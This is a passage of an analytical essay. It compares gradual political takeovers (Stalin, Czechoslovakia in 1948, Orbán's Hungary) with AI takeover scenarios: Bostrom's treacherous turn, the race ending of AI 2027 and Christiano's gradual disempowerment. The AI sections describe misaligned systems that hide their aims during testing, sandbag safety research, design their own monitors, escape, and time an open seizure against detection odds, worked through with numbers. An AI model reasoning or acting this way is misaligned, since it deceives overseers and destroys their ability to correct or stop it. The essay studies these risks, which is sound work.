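Polls of this kind record what people want under today's pressure, but they don't measure how much people could bear under a blockade. Spain, for example, did not want to give up Florida but ceded it anyway. A March 2026 poll summarised by Chinascope may be a better sign of willingness to resist. In that poll, more than 60 percent supported a special defence budget of about $39 billion, mainly for American weapons.

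Local elections on 28 November 2026 gave Beijing little encouragement. The DPP, which Beijing regards as separatist, doubled its share of the 22 cities and counties from five to ten, while the KMT fell from 14 to 11 but kept Taipei. The campaign was mostly about housing costs and the distribution of wealth, according to Hindustan Times' *Taiwan's ruling party secures decade-best result in local polls, opposition retains Taipei* (2026), so the vote was not a referendum on China. The 2028 presidential election will test opinion on China more directly, because the winner will decide how Taiwan responds to Beijing.

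## Taking control from inside: Stalin, Czechoslovakia in 1948, and Hungary since 2010

A politician who already holds office can use its powers to weaken the people who could remove him, an advantage China lacks in Taiwan. Most of these uses look like ordinary administration, such as promoting an official or changing a voting rule, and colleagues who might object often benefit from them for a while. Joseph Stalin gained control of the Soviet Union this way during the 1920s, and historians still disagree about exactly when. The Czechoslovak Communists prepared in much the same way but completed their takeover during a few days of public crisis in February 1948. Viktor Orbán spent sixteen years strengthening his hold on Hungary, then lost an election in April 2026.

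### Stalin as General Secretary

Stalin became General Secretary of the Communist Party in April 1922. Formally, he answered to his colleagues. The party congress elected the Central Committee, which elected the Politburo, the small committee that decided policy. But Stalin controlled the Secretariat and the Orgburo, the two bodies that handled appointments, so he had a large say in who ran the party in the provinces. Provincial leaders in turn influenced who went to the congress. Stalin could therefore help choose the people who would later judge him. Anyone who organised votes against him also risked punishment, because the party had banned factions in 1921.

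Souvarine, a French communist and early biographer of Stalin, wrote that Stalin worked in secret: "one by one, he rearranged the personnel of the machine". Transferring one provincial secretary was hardly worth a fight in the Politburo, and Stalin's colleagues could rarely tell whether he had ordered the transfer for the party's benefit or his own.

The post also gave him some control over information. Rees's *Leaders and Their Institutions* describes earlier research by Niels Erik Rosenfeldt, who thought that Stalin's private office and parts of the party apparatus were the main centres for making policy and checking that officials carried it out. Between 1923 and 1925 Leon Trotsky complained repeatedly that Stalin and his allies settled key questions before the Politburo met.

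In January 1923 Lenin added a postscript to his political testament, recommending that the party remove Stalin as General Secretary. The other leaders knew this when they let Stalin keep the post after Lenin's death in 1924. Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, then Stalin's allies, were more afraid of Trotsky, who had built the Red Army. Trotsky lost his post as war commissar in January 1925. That December Kamenev denounced the General Secretary's near-dictatorial powers at a party congress, but he and Zinoviev were now in the minority. By the end of 1926 they and Trotsky had lost their seats in the Politburo.

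Nikolai Bukharin had helped Stalin defeat earlier rivals. When Bukharin's group opposed Stalin in the Politburo in 1928, Stalin gave votes to leading members of the party's disciplinary commission, who normally attended without a vote. Bukharin lost his Politburo seat in November 1929.

### Why his rivals helped him

Oddly, each group of Stalin's rivals helped him against the one before. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) summarises a model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues which suggests that they should have foreseen the danger to themselves. In the model, any group inside a ruling coalition can eliminate the other members if it is stronger than they are, but the survivors cannot credibly promise not to eliminate more of their own members later.

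Suppose three leaders have power of 3, 4 and 5. The two weaker ones could get rid of the strongest, but the weakest won't agree because his partner would then get rid of him, so all three stay. If there is also a fourth leader with power of 10, the original three can safely combine against him, because they know that none of them will be removed afterwards. Acemoglu and colleagues liken this to what happened to Lavrentii Beria, the secret police chief whom the other Soviet leaders eliminated after Stalin's death.

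If a fifth leader with power of 20 joins the group, the other four have a combined power of 22 and could defeat him together. But the most powerful of the four, with 10, refuses to join them because he would be removed next, so the fifth leader is safe. Gehlbach and his co-authors suggest thinking of the fifth leader as Stalin.

By this reasoning, Zinoviev and Kamenev should have thought harder about what would follow Trotsky's defeat. Rees concludes from the archives that well-informed people already saw Stalin as the favourite to succeed Lenin, which counts against the common explanation that the two men took him for a mediocrity. They seem more likely to have misjudged how fast his position was improving. The model holds each leader's power fixed, whereas Stalin could raise his own between contests by appointing more officials.

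Stalin's appointments may not fully explain his rise. Since the Soviet archives opened, historians have found more reason to doubt that officials were personally loyal to him merely because he had promoted them. Some probably voted with him because they preferred his policies or disliked his rivals. Rees also thinks earlier writers may have exaggerated the role of the Secretariat and the Orgburo. Stalin therefore rose partly by winning arguments, and an observer in 1925 could reasonably have thought this was the whole explanation.

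### Rival dates for the takeover

According to Rees, some historians held that Stalin was already the effective ruler when Lenin died in 1924. Others dated the start of Stalin's rule to the celebrations of his fiftieth birthday in December 1929, or to the terror of 1936 to 1938. Nikita Khrushchev, who later led the Soviet Union, dated the breakdown of collective leadership from 1934.

These dates differ partly because they mark different things, such as when Stalin became the strongest leader, when he stopped losing votes, or when he could have a colleague shot. For the last-slice problem, the relevant date is when his colleagues could no longer remove him without risking more than they were willing to, and no event marks it. The defeat of Bukharin in 1929 is a reasonable guess. Some stories say that the Politburo stopped Stalin from executing a critic, Martemyan Ryutin, in 1932, and that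 delegates to the 1934 congress discussed replacing Stalin with Sergei Kirov, the Leningrad party chief. If these stories are true, the point of no return came later. But both seem to go back to one émigré writer, Boris Nicolaevsky, so they are weak evidence.

The Politburo met less and less often, though no one abolished it. Rees finds that it met weekly until September 1929. It held 47 meetings in 1932, 24 in 1933 and nine in 1936, and the records list none for the second half of 1937. Between meetings, Stalin's office consulted members individually, and they very rarely disagreed. Someone waiting for a formal announcement of dictatorship would have seen only a gradual decline in meetings.

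### Svolik's model of power-sharing

Milan Svolik offered a general explanation of such cases in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009). He starts from the problem that no court can enforce a bargain between a dictator and his allies. The dictator can use his position to take more power at their expense. They can try to deter him by threatening a coup, but a coup is dangerous, and they see his actions only imperfectly.

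Some illustrative numbers (not Svolik's) show how the threat of a coup can disappear. Suppose the allies would have 100 after a successful coup and nothing after a failed one. At first they have 50 if they stay loyal, and a coup would succeed six times in ten. An attempt is worth 60 to them, so they would act if they caught the ruler taking more, and he has to be careful. After he has got away with several gains, loyalty is worth only 40, but a coup would now succeed just three times in ten, so an attempt is worth 30. The allies would no longer attempt a coup, even though they are worse off than before.

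Svolik calls a dictatorship contested while the allies can still credibly threaten the ruler, and established once they cannot. In the example, the gain that makes the dictatorship established can be as small as any other, like the fifteenth slice in the example of Fearon's model.

The ruler still has to weaken his allies faster than he impoverishes them. If he left them with 20 instead of 40, a coup worth 30 would be attractive again. By the late 1930s Stalin was taking everything from many of his colleagues, including their lives. The model would therefore predict resistance unless they had almost no chance of success or each hoped to be spared, and both were probably true.

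Because the allies have poor information, they would often risk their lives over an innocent reshuffle if they attacked at every suspicious sign. They have to let some signs pass, as the responder does in Wolitzky's model of imperfectly observed claims. In Svolik's setting, however, a ruler who gets away with enough gains becomes harder to punish for the next one.

Svolik later collected data on dictators who held office between 1946 and 2008. About two-thirds lost power by unconstitutional means, and insiders overthrew more than two-thirds of those. The median time in office was about three and a half years, but the range ran from days to nearly fifty years. Gehlbach and colleagues, citing the same research, report that the military took part in almost half of all leadership changes and that about a third involved open violence.

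Allies are therefore a real threat, and most rulers do not escape it for long. Tenures vary widely, as they would if a few rulers became established and the rest did not, but this does not prove that any ruler crossed a threshold. Some may have been stronger from their first day, and they would outlast the weak ones even if nobody's position ever changed. Stalin's case is useful because it follows one ruler over time, and he apparently could no longer be removed in 1933, though he could have been in 1923.

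Stalin fits the model less well in another way, because his colleagues could see him defeat Trotsky, Zinoviev and Bukharin, and Kamenev complained about him to a full congress. They lacked a way to act together more than they lacked information. Each of them would have benefited from restraining Stalin, but whoever spoke first would have taken most of the risk, so each was tempted to leave that to someone else.

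Regular meetings can reduce both problems. Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, argue that parties and legislatures help a dictator and his allies to share power, but only while the allies can credibly threaten rebellion. This suggests a way to read the Politburo's decline. If weekly meetings depended on its members' ability to punish Stalin, the meetings would become rarer only after that ability had gone. The fall in 1933 would then be a late symptom of the point of no return. (Rees gives other causes too, including the famine and the threat of war.)

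### The original salami tactics

The Hungarian Communists had to take power from other parties, and the term "salami tactics" comes from how they did it. The Smallholders' Party won an outright majority in the 1945 election, but the Soviet occupiers made it share power with the Communists and two smaller parties. In March 1946 the Communists formed a Left Bloc with those two parties and the trade unions. They accused Smallholder politicians of being fascists or fascist sympathisers and pressed the party to expel them. The party gave up its right wing, then its centre, and then the more independent members of its left, until few members remained who refused to collaborate.

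The Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi usually gets credit for the phrase, but the historian Norman Stone thinks it may have come from Zoltán Pfeiffer, one of Rákosi's fiercest opponents, in which case it began as an accusation.

The Left Bloc had 162 of 421 seats in 1946. In August 1947 the Communists used forged voting papers so that some of their supporters could vote more than once, but the bloc still won only 203 of 411 seats, just under half. Its main advantage was the Soviet army, which was in the country throughout. Each expulsion was small enough for the Smallholders to accept, but they could not safely have resisted a large one either. So the case that gave the method its name is poor evidence that small gains work without force behind them.

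### Czechoslovakia in February 1948

The Soviet army had left Czechoslovakia at the end of 1945, and the Communists were popular. They won 38 percent of the vote in the free election of 1946, and their leader, Klement Gottwald, became prime minister of a coalition in which nine of the 26 ministers were Communists. One of them, Václav Nosek, had run the Interior Ministry since April 1945, which gave him control of the police. The defence minister, Ludvík Svoboda, belonged to no party but had helped Communists rise in the officer corps.

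By the summer of 1947 the party was losing support. Farmers feared collectivisation, workers resented demands to produce more for the same wages, and many people disliked the behaviour of Nosek's police. Most observers expected the Communists to lose badly at the election due in May 1948. The party could no longer count on winning power through votes, and if it lost the Interior Ministry it might lose the police as well. Moscow was also pressing the Communists to complete their takeover.

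The Communists' opponents also felt they had little time. In February 1948 a majority of the cabinet told Nosek to stop packing the police with Communists and to reinstate eight senior officers. He refused. On 21 February twelve ministers resigned, expecting President Edvard Beneš to reject their resignations and force Gottwald to give way or call an early election.

Resigning would have been a sensible move in an ordinary cabinet crisis, but the twelve ministers who resigned were fewer than half the cabinet, so Gottwald could stay in office and ask Beneš to replace them. The Communists sent armed militia and police into Prague, occupied the ministries of those who had resigned, and threatened a general strike. Svoboda kept the army in its barracks. A visiting Soviet deputy foreign minister offered Soviet troops, but Gottwald declined because he thought the pressure on Beneš would be enough.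 On 25 February Beneš accepted the resignations and appointed the government that Gottwald wanted.

The new cabinet still looked like a coalition, with 13 Communists and 12 others, but the Communists had chosen most of the others for their obedience. In March parliament approved the new government by 230 votes to none. Voters had a single list of candidates at the election on 30 May, and Beneš resigned in June.

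Control of the police was the decisive earlier gain because it made resistance more dangerous before the Communists tried to take over the government itself. Nosek only needed President Beneš to believe that resistance would lead to a civil war, which might bring in the Soviet army. He did not need the police to arrest Beneš.

Even so, the step was contestable. The historian John Grenville thought that the Communists could not have formed a government if Beneš had held firm. Legally, that is true, and Gottwald wanted a lawful appointment badly enough to wait four days for it. It is less clear what the militia would have done if Beneš had refused. Beneš was ill, he had seen the Western powers abandon his country to Hitler in 1938, and the army's leadership was unreliable.

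At home, resistance was slight. Students demonstrated until the police dispersed them, and nine members of parliament gave up their seats. Thousands of people fled abroad, including many of those most likely to organise against the new government. The best time to resist had been earlier, when Nosek was filling the police with Communists, but each appointment was then a dispute about personnel within a coalition.

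Western governments condemned the takeover and responded on a large scale outside Czechoslovakia. Britain, France and the Low Countries signed a defence treaty in Brussels on 17 March. The US Congress soon approved Marshall Plan aid to Western Europe, and NATO followed in 1949. As after Crimea, these measures made another seizure harder without reversing the one that had already happened. Western governments had no troops in the country, and Beneš himself had appointed the government they would have had to remove. Once the crisis was unmistakable, they had perhaps four days to influence him.

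### Hungary under Orbán

Viktor Orbán began with a much stronger mandate. In 2010 his party, Fidesz, and its small ally won about 53 percent of the vote and two-thirds of the seats, which was enough to change the constitution without anyone else's consent. They used this power in several ways:

- In 2011 they passed a new constitution with only their own votes. It left many important subjects to "cardinal laws", which a later parliament can change only with a two-thirds majority.
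- They enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15, gave themselves the power to nominate judges without the opposition, and limited the court's review of budget and tax laws.
- They cut the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which forced out many senior judges at once. The EU's highest court ruled against this in 2012, but by then other people held many of the posts.
- They reduced parliament from 386 seats to 199, redrew the constituencies, and wrote election rules that favoured the largest party.
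- They set up a media regulator whose members served for nine years, and in 2018 friendly owners gave more than 400 news outlets to a single foundation.

Orbán did nearly all this through published laws, so the changes were easy to see. The EU eventually held back billions in aid over breaches of the rule of law. Orbán still won again in 2014, 2018 and 2022, each time with two-thirds of the seats. By 2022, an observer could easily have concluded that Hungary had passed the point of no return.

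Orbán lost the election of 12 April 2026 to Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz supporter who led a new centre-right party, Tisza. Xinhua's *Hungary's Tisza party wins parliamentary elections, defeating Orban's ruling coalition* (2026) reports that Orbán called the result "painful but unambiguous" and congratulated the winners. With nearly all the votes counted, Tisza had 138 of the 199 seats. *Breaking the Spell* (2026), an advocacy group's review of the first hundred days of the transition, gives later figures of 141 seats and 55.3 percent of the vote for Tisza, and 52 seats and 36.7 percent for Fidesz.

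The size of the victory mattered a great deal. Tisza won eight more seats than the 133 of 199 needed for a two-thirds majority. According to blue News' *Magyar's party wins two-thirds majority* (2026), this allowed Magyar to amend the constitution and replace officials whom Orbán had appointed. With a smaller majority, he would have taken office but faced a Constitutional Court that could block his reforms. Because of Orbán's earlier gains, his opponents needed more votes than he had to remove him from office, and many more to undo the changes he had made.

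The election rules made the larger task easier. Under a strictly proportional system, 55.3 percent of the vote would have given Tisza about 110 seats, far too few to change the constitution. It got 71 percent of the seats because the rules Fidesz had written rewarded the largest party, which was now Tisza. An actor who tilts elections towards the largest party risks helping a rival, a risk that cancelling elections would avoid.

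Tisza then moved quickly. *Breaking the Spell* describes changes, some of them controversial, to the presidency, the Constitutional Court, the judiciary, the media and the cardinal laws, as well as a new agency to recover public assets. It estimates that €16.4 billion in frozen EU funds was at stake. According to *Hungary Politics Explained, Who Holds Power in 2026* (Petrov, 2026), by late October the government had an agreement with the EU on these funds and was pursuing a campaign against corruption. Tisza has also promised a new constitution, with a referendum at the end of the process. *Breaking the Spell* plainly welcomes the change of government but still asks whether Tisza will give up rules that now work in its favour.

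*Orban se nakon sloma vratio u velikom stilu* (Jutarnji list, 2026) reports that Fidesz re-elected Orbán as its leader in June, although some former loyalists wanted him to go. The next election is due in 2030.

Orbán therefore never had decisive control, or at least did not have it in 2026. His opponents had to campaign hard, but they removed him. To keep power, he would have had to stop the vote or reject the count, the kind of open act he had avoided for sixteen years. We do not know whether he considered it. He may have judged that officials would not obey or that the EU would respond far more severely than before, or he may never have wanted power on those terms. If he did not, we cannot learn from his case whether a leader who did would have needed to seize it openly.

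Magyar's career also shows how elections make it less risky for a disaffected ally to challenge a ruler. In the example used for Svolik's model, a failed coup leaves the allies with nothing, so they need good odds before they act. Someone who leaves the ruling party and loses an election usually keeps his life and freedom, so he can try even when his chances are poor, and if he fails, someone else can try too.

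### The three cases compared

| | Stalin | Czechoslovakia | Orbán's Hungary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a discrete step? | None that historians agree on | Yes, Beneš's appointment of the new government on 25 February 1948 | None that gave Orbán decisive control; the election of April 2026 transferred power away from him |
| Did those able to contest it see it in time? | They saw most of the gains, but often helped to make them | Beneš did, though he feared a civil war; Western governments had only days and few means | Yes, the gains were public and voters could still remove him |
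| Did their response reverse it? | No | No | It removed him, and the new government is undoing many of his changes |

In all three cases, a scheduled contest threatened the side seeking more power. Stalin faced party congresses, the Czechoslovak Communists faced an election in May 1948, and Orbán faced one every four years. The contests had very different effects because each side had gained different things beforehand.

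Stalin had helped to decide who the voting delegates at each party congress would be, so he never needed to close a congress down. The Czechoslovak Communists controlled the police but not the voters, and they had about three months before an election they expected to lose, which is a large part of why their takeover happened at an identifiable time. Orbán made himself harder to remove by influencing how Hungarians voted, what news they saw and how their votes became seats, but about eight million people still chose for themselves, so he could not prevent them from voting him out.

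Stalin's congresses support the earlier objection to Milevski that gradual changes can largely settle a choice before the day people make it. A contest with a fixed date forces an open step only if the side seeking power does not already control who decides it.

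## AI takeover scenarios that include an open seizure

A company that runs an AI system can retrain it, replace it or switch it off at any time, without waiting for a party congress or an election. A misaligned AI with ambitions of its own would have to overcome that power. In the best-known accounts, it hides its aims while people can still stop it and strikes openly once they can't.

Such an AI might want power only as a means to its other aims. Whatever it is trying to do, it can probably do more of it with more computers, money and influence, and much less if someone switches it off or changes its aims. Philosophers call this the instrumental convergence thesis. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, defend it for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that is much better than people at every kind of intellectual work. They think the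 danger is greatest with aims that have no limits in time or space, such as maximising pleasure, because extreme power helps more with those than with a limited aim such as having fun tonight. They find the argument credible but think that establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence.

### Bostrom's treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic account in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In an excerpt, *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines years of accidents with driverless trucks and military drones. Engineers make the systems smarter, the accidents become rarer, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. A research group then builds a more general AI and tests it in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the outside world. The AI's behaviour inspires more confidence as its intelligence grows, so the group releases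 it.

Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn" in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, then strikes "without warning or provocation" once it is strong enough and begins to remake the world according to its own values. Testing its behaviour beforehand could not have revealed this, because an AI biding its time would pass the same tests as one that shared its makers' aims.

An AI is strong enough when it has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that any attempt to stop it will fail. This is a stronger position than decisive control, because the AI is safe even from people who would accept any loss to remove it. According to the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), Bostrom's argument that superintelligence might bring catastrophe relies partly on the thesis that the first superintelligence could gain such an advantage simply by being first.

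A treacherous turn therefore includes a discrete step that nobody can contest. The AI acts at an identifiable time, and everyone may notice, but it has waited until people can no longer stop it. This depends on the AI judging its own strength correctly. Putin probably expected a quick victory when he invaded Ukraine in 2022, and an AI that overestimated its strength in the same way would give people a chance to stop it.

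Bostrom warns that an AI might behave well for reasons other than its own survival. It might accept being shut down if it expected its makers to give the next system similar aims. It might even malfunction on purpose, in a way that misled the engineers who examined the failure into trusting the next system more. The AI also doesn't need to have planned anything from the start. Bostrom imagines one whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. It gives good advice and earns money until it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more reliably. Until then, there is no plot for anyone to discover. If the AI is still weak when it has the idea, it may hide it until it is stronger.

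### The race ending of *AI 2027*

The idea of a treacherous turn does not depend on any particular route from the sandbox to a decisive strategic advantage. *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes one possible route in a month-by-month story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging. The story has two endings, and people keep control in the one called "slowdown". The forecasters wrote the other ending, "race", first, following what seemed most plausible to them.

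By the late summer of 2027, AI systems do most of OpenBrain's research. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, has stolen one of its earlier models and is about two months behind. The race ending then runs as follows:

- September 2027: OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and thinks about 50 times as fast. Agent-4 also handles the company's cybersecurity. An older model, Agent-3, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their work on some safety research, as if the noise had disrupted an effort to do that work badly.
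- October 2027: Someone leaks the safety team's warning to the New York Times. The government sets up a joint committee with the company, and worried researchers ask it to stop using Agent-4. The evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is close behind, so the committee votes 6–4 to carry on.
- November 2027: Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests instead of following the company's rules. OpenBrain puts Agent-5 to work and soon gives it more autonomy in product development, lobbying and defence research.
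- December 2027: Cabinet members, leading legislators and military commanders can consult Agent-5 directly, and most people with access do so for hours a day. Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup, but people could probably still "pull the plug", so it goes on building influence.
- 2028: Officials almost always accept Agent-5's recommendations. It persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while China's AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Both countries let AI systems run special industrial zones, which by the end of the year are producing a million robots a month.
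- 2029: The two countries agree to replace their AIs with a joint successor, Consensus-1. They think it will serve both peoples, but it is really a compromise between two misaligned AIs.
- 2030: Consensus-1 gets permission to build in areas where people live and then finds the people in its way. In the middle of the year it kills almost everyone in a sudden attack.

The AIs gain authority in stages. Agent-4 has considerable practical control over OpenBrain by September 2027, and the company formally extends Agent-5's autonomy in November. By mid-2028 Agent-5 has almost complete control of the company's computers, though it still needs permission for major decisions. The forecasters say the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

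People turn down two chances to hold the AIs back. In October the committee votes to keep using Agent-4. In November China's leader, frightened by the case that AI systems are misaligned, offers major concessions for a treaty to pause development. Most Americans favour talks, but the president decides to keep racing. People probably have their last plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027. The takeover becomes visible to everyone in mid-2030, about two and a half years later.

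The attack is open and happens at a definite time, but people have already lost control by then, and no event in December 2027 marks the loss. The closest thing to a discrete step is the 6–4 vote, which people took themselves. It was contestable, since they could have reversed it for perhaps two months afterward. They had also been warned, much as Stalin's colleagues knew Lenin had advised removing him when they let him keep his post.

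In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview with host Daniel Filan, Lifland put the point of no return in late 2027 and explained the long delay before the attack. He said the AI waits to be extremely sure that its factories and power plants can run without people, and because it loses little by waiting. He added that the team had not thought much about the exact timing.

Lifland also thinks it less than 50 percent likely that a misaligned AI would kill everyone, because keeping people alive would use so few of its resources. Many of the other forecasters were close to 50 percent when they wrote the scenario, so they did not think that loss of control had to lead to killing either. An AI that had taken control might still make its power obvious, such as by moving everyone off the land it wanted, but it would not need to do so to gain control.

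### Why an AI might have to break openly

One reason to expect an open break is that people start with the law and the weapons on their side. Kokotajlo and Lifland write in their notes to the scenario that Agent-5 is patient in late 2027 partly because people still have greater physical capabilities and control nuclear weapons. If an AI needs something that people will never authorise, it has to take it. A manual switch for the data centres would be like the river in Fearon's model, because the AI's prospects would change abruptly once people could no longer use the switch. But in the scenario people hand over much of what protects them, including some of their weapons, so the AI doesn't need to seize it. People's legal authority and physical force would make an open break necessary only if they refused to give up something essential.

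Competition from rival AIs might also force an AI to act openly. OpenBrain has a clear lead over other American companies in the scenario, but Lifland told AXRP that he now thinks a close race is more likely. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores such a race, with two American competitors only a month behind OpenBrain. An AI that expected a competitor to overtake it would be like a declining state considering a preventive war. Lifland suggests that a misaligned AI might have to escape if other companies' AIs were aligned and could prove that it wasn't.

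But competition could also keep an AI quiet. People could use the other AIs to watch for runaway systems, which would make escape riskier for an AI. If the competitors were also misaligned, they might all prefer a deal to a fight, as the American and Chinese AIs do in 2029. Lifland thinks they could probably cooperate, but he is unsure because it would depend on how similar their goals were.

Waiting is also risky if people might discover the AI's aims and retrain it. Suppose an attempt to seize control would succeed six times in ten today and nine times in ten a year from now. If people have a one-in-ten chance of catching the AI during that year, its overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, so it should wait. If they have a four-in-ten chance of catching it, waiting gives it only 0.6 × 0.9, or 54 percent, so it should act now. (These numbers are only an illustration, and they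 assume that the AI knows the odds and can win only by an open attempt.)

Better detection would therefore help people even if it never caught anything, because when they are likely to catch the AI, it acts immediately, while they can still contest the seizure. They keep control 40 percent of the time in that case, which is still too low to rely on, but only 19 percent of the time when they are unlikely to catch the AI and it waits.

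An AI that expected its makers to replace it would have even less reason to wait. Agent-4 can stay where it is because it can pass on its aims to Agent-5. Lifland thinks escaping the data centre makes the most sense for an AI that can't do this and would lose whether or not it stayed. Kokotajlo and Lifland give two other reasons an AI might try to escape. People who caught it might respond hastily and ineffectively because they were in a race, and copies outside could act more quickly and aggressively because they would no longer need human approval.

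An escape would not by itself give an AI control of anything important. The leading companies own most of the powerful chips, so an escaped AI would probably fall behind the AIs still inside those companies. The more widely it spread, the more likely people would be to notice it and unite against it. It could look for a country willing to host it. Lifland says that in the follow-up scenario, an AI arranges for China to steal it and makes the theft look like ordinary espionage. But Lifland thinks an AI would be in a much stronger position if it stayed inside the leading company, where it might get to advise the company and later the government.

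### Why an AI might not bother

If an open attempt fails, people will know what the AI wants and will probably shut it down, search for copies and distrust similar systems. An AI caught doing something minor can still pass it off as an error, just as Schelling's intruder can call his trespass an accident. Agent-4 survives being caught in roughly this way, because each piece of evidence against it has an innocent explanation.

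An AI may also lose very little by waiting. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that if Agent-5 started to colonise space a few years later, it would lose only a tiny fraction of what it could eventually reach, whereas a failed coup might let people stop it permanently. This argument assumes an AI with vast, long-term aims. An AI that wanted something this year would have more reason to hurry, but less need to control the whole world.

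The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin doubts that most AIs would attempt a takeover. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung report his argument that extreme power does not generally serve an AI's goals better than moderate power, and that trying to disempower humanity has drawbacks as well as benefits. They reply that a sufficiently superior AI could do it easily, so the drawbacks would be small. Their reply is reasonable if humans can no longer resist the AI, but while they still can, the drawbacks Sharadin describes give it a reason to prefer small gains to an open attempt.

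Some AIs might not weigh these costs. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also consider the objection that training may produce a collection of competing habits instead of a single goal pursued consistently. They answer that a capable AI could still plan and would see that power is useful. That may be right, but such an AI might plan well in some situations and badly in others. It could try to seize control much too early, or never try.

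An open break also becomes unnecessary if the AI's influence keeps growing. In the numerical example, the AI eventually acts because the risk of detection outweighs the benefit of waiting. In the scenario, that risk falls because Agent-5 designs much of the system meant to monitor it. Agent-5's chances of success also keep rising, so it should keep waiting until there is nothing left to seize. Without the 2030 attack, the race ending would look much like gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence without any coordinated seizure, except that the AIs intend the outcome.

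### What the scenario can show

*AI 2027* shows how a misaligned AI could gain control without escaping or defeating anyone in battle. The scenario is specific enough that readers can say which step they find implausible. It also identifies a few decisions that might matter a lot, such as the October vote. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people, which probably made the story more coherent.

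Specific detail also makes a story less likely. If a plot needs five developments, each with a 70 percent chance given the ones before, it has a 17 percent chance of happening as written. Lifland told AXRP that his team gave the particular goals they chose for their AI perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance. He said they made the AI misaligned largely because that was the team's median view when they started. The scenario is therefore not independent evidence that such an AI would be misaligned.

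The race ending can't show whether takeover requires an open act, because the forecasters decided what the AI would do and when. They compare predicting its actions to predicting the chess moves of a much better player. Like Bostrom, they imagine an AI that judges its own strength correctly, so it never gives people a good opportunity to fight back. A less careful AI might give them one, but the race ending doesn't cover that case.

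The forecasters have revised their timelines several times. When they published the scenario, 2027 was their most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were later. In July 2025 they made their median for a superhuman coder a year and a half later. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave earlier medians for an automated coder, a slightly weaker system that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount.

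In its update for the second quarter of 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was running at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed. At 75 percent, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 percent in early 2028. These forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no allowance for governments slowing it down. The group also acknowledged some misses. China does not seem to have merged its AI projects, which it had done by then in the scenario, and a survey used to track public attention to AI had not moved.

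The scenario's relatively good record on the speed of progress up to 2026 is weak evidence of how an AI would behave in 2027 or 2030. But the pace does affect how long people would have to respond. AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year in the scenario, whereas Lifland's median estimate, as of August 2026, was two years. A slower transition would give a committee like OpenBrain's more time to gather evidence and vote again, but it would also give the AI longer to win the members' trust.

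## Gradual disempowerment: loss of control without a seizure

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AIs plan for people to hand over most of their power before the AIs attack, and people do. Some researchers think people could lose control in much the same way even if no AI planned it. This is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government. If it is possible, people could lose control without a last slice they could see and contest.

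### Christiano's two failures

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described an early version of this idea in the 2019 blog post *What failure looks like*. He thought the usual picture of catastrophe, in which a powerful AI surprises its makers and quickly overwhelms everyone, was probably wrong. He offered two alternatives, which he called "going out with a whimper" and "going out with a bang".

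People could lose control gradually because machine learning works best on goals that people can measure. A system can learn by trial and error how to get Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because nobody can score that over a short period. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crimes than actual crimes. As AI becomes more powerful, police forces might get better at hiding their failures, and companies at manipulating their customers. People would notice some of this and choose better measures, but eventually that job would become too complicated for them, and they would give it to AI systems that also pursue measurable goals.

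No AI takes over in Christiano's story, and "there may not be any discrete point where consensus recognizes" that things have gone wrong. People really get richer for a while, so experts can reasonably disagree about whether there is a problem. Christiano expects the public to demand reform and some governments to slow down, but he thinks those governments would quickly fall behind economically and militarily.

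In the bang scenario, AI systems seek influence for themselves. Like the AI in Bostrom's treacherous turn, they would mostly be useful and look harmless at first, so training would not weed them out. Occasionally one might fail badly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. If people fixed the small failures promptly, they might never see a medium-sized one frightening enough to prompt a larger response.

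In time, society would depend on so many automated systems that it couldn't recover if they failed together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack could then make a few fail, and those failures could cause others. Influence-seeking systems would stop cooperating, since they would now gain more from controlling what was left.

Everyone would notice this event, but the point of no return comes earlier, when people could no longer recover from such a failure. Christiano also imagines a quiet version, in which military leaders issue an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. The leaders would learn at a definite time that they had lost control, though they might have lost it long before.

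The incentives behind the bang are open to doubt. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, pointed out in the comments that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they might police each other. World leaders could all launch coups tomorrow, but this is unlikely because they have no way to coordinate. Wei Dai replied that many Chinese military commanders had become warlords around the same time without much coordination. Ngo still thought the outcome depended on whether enough systems could act together against the others, which seems right. If they couldn't, there might be many local failures but no general one.

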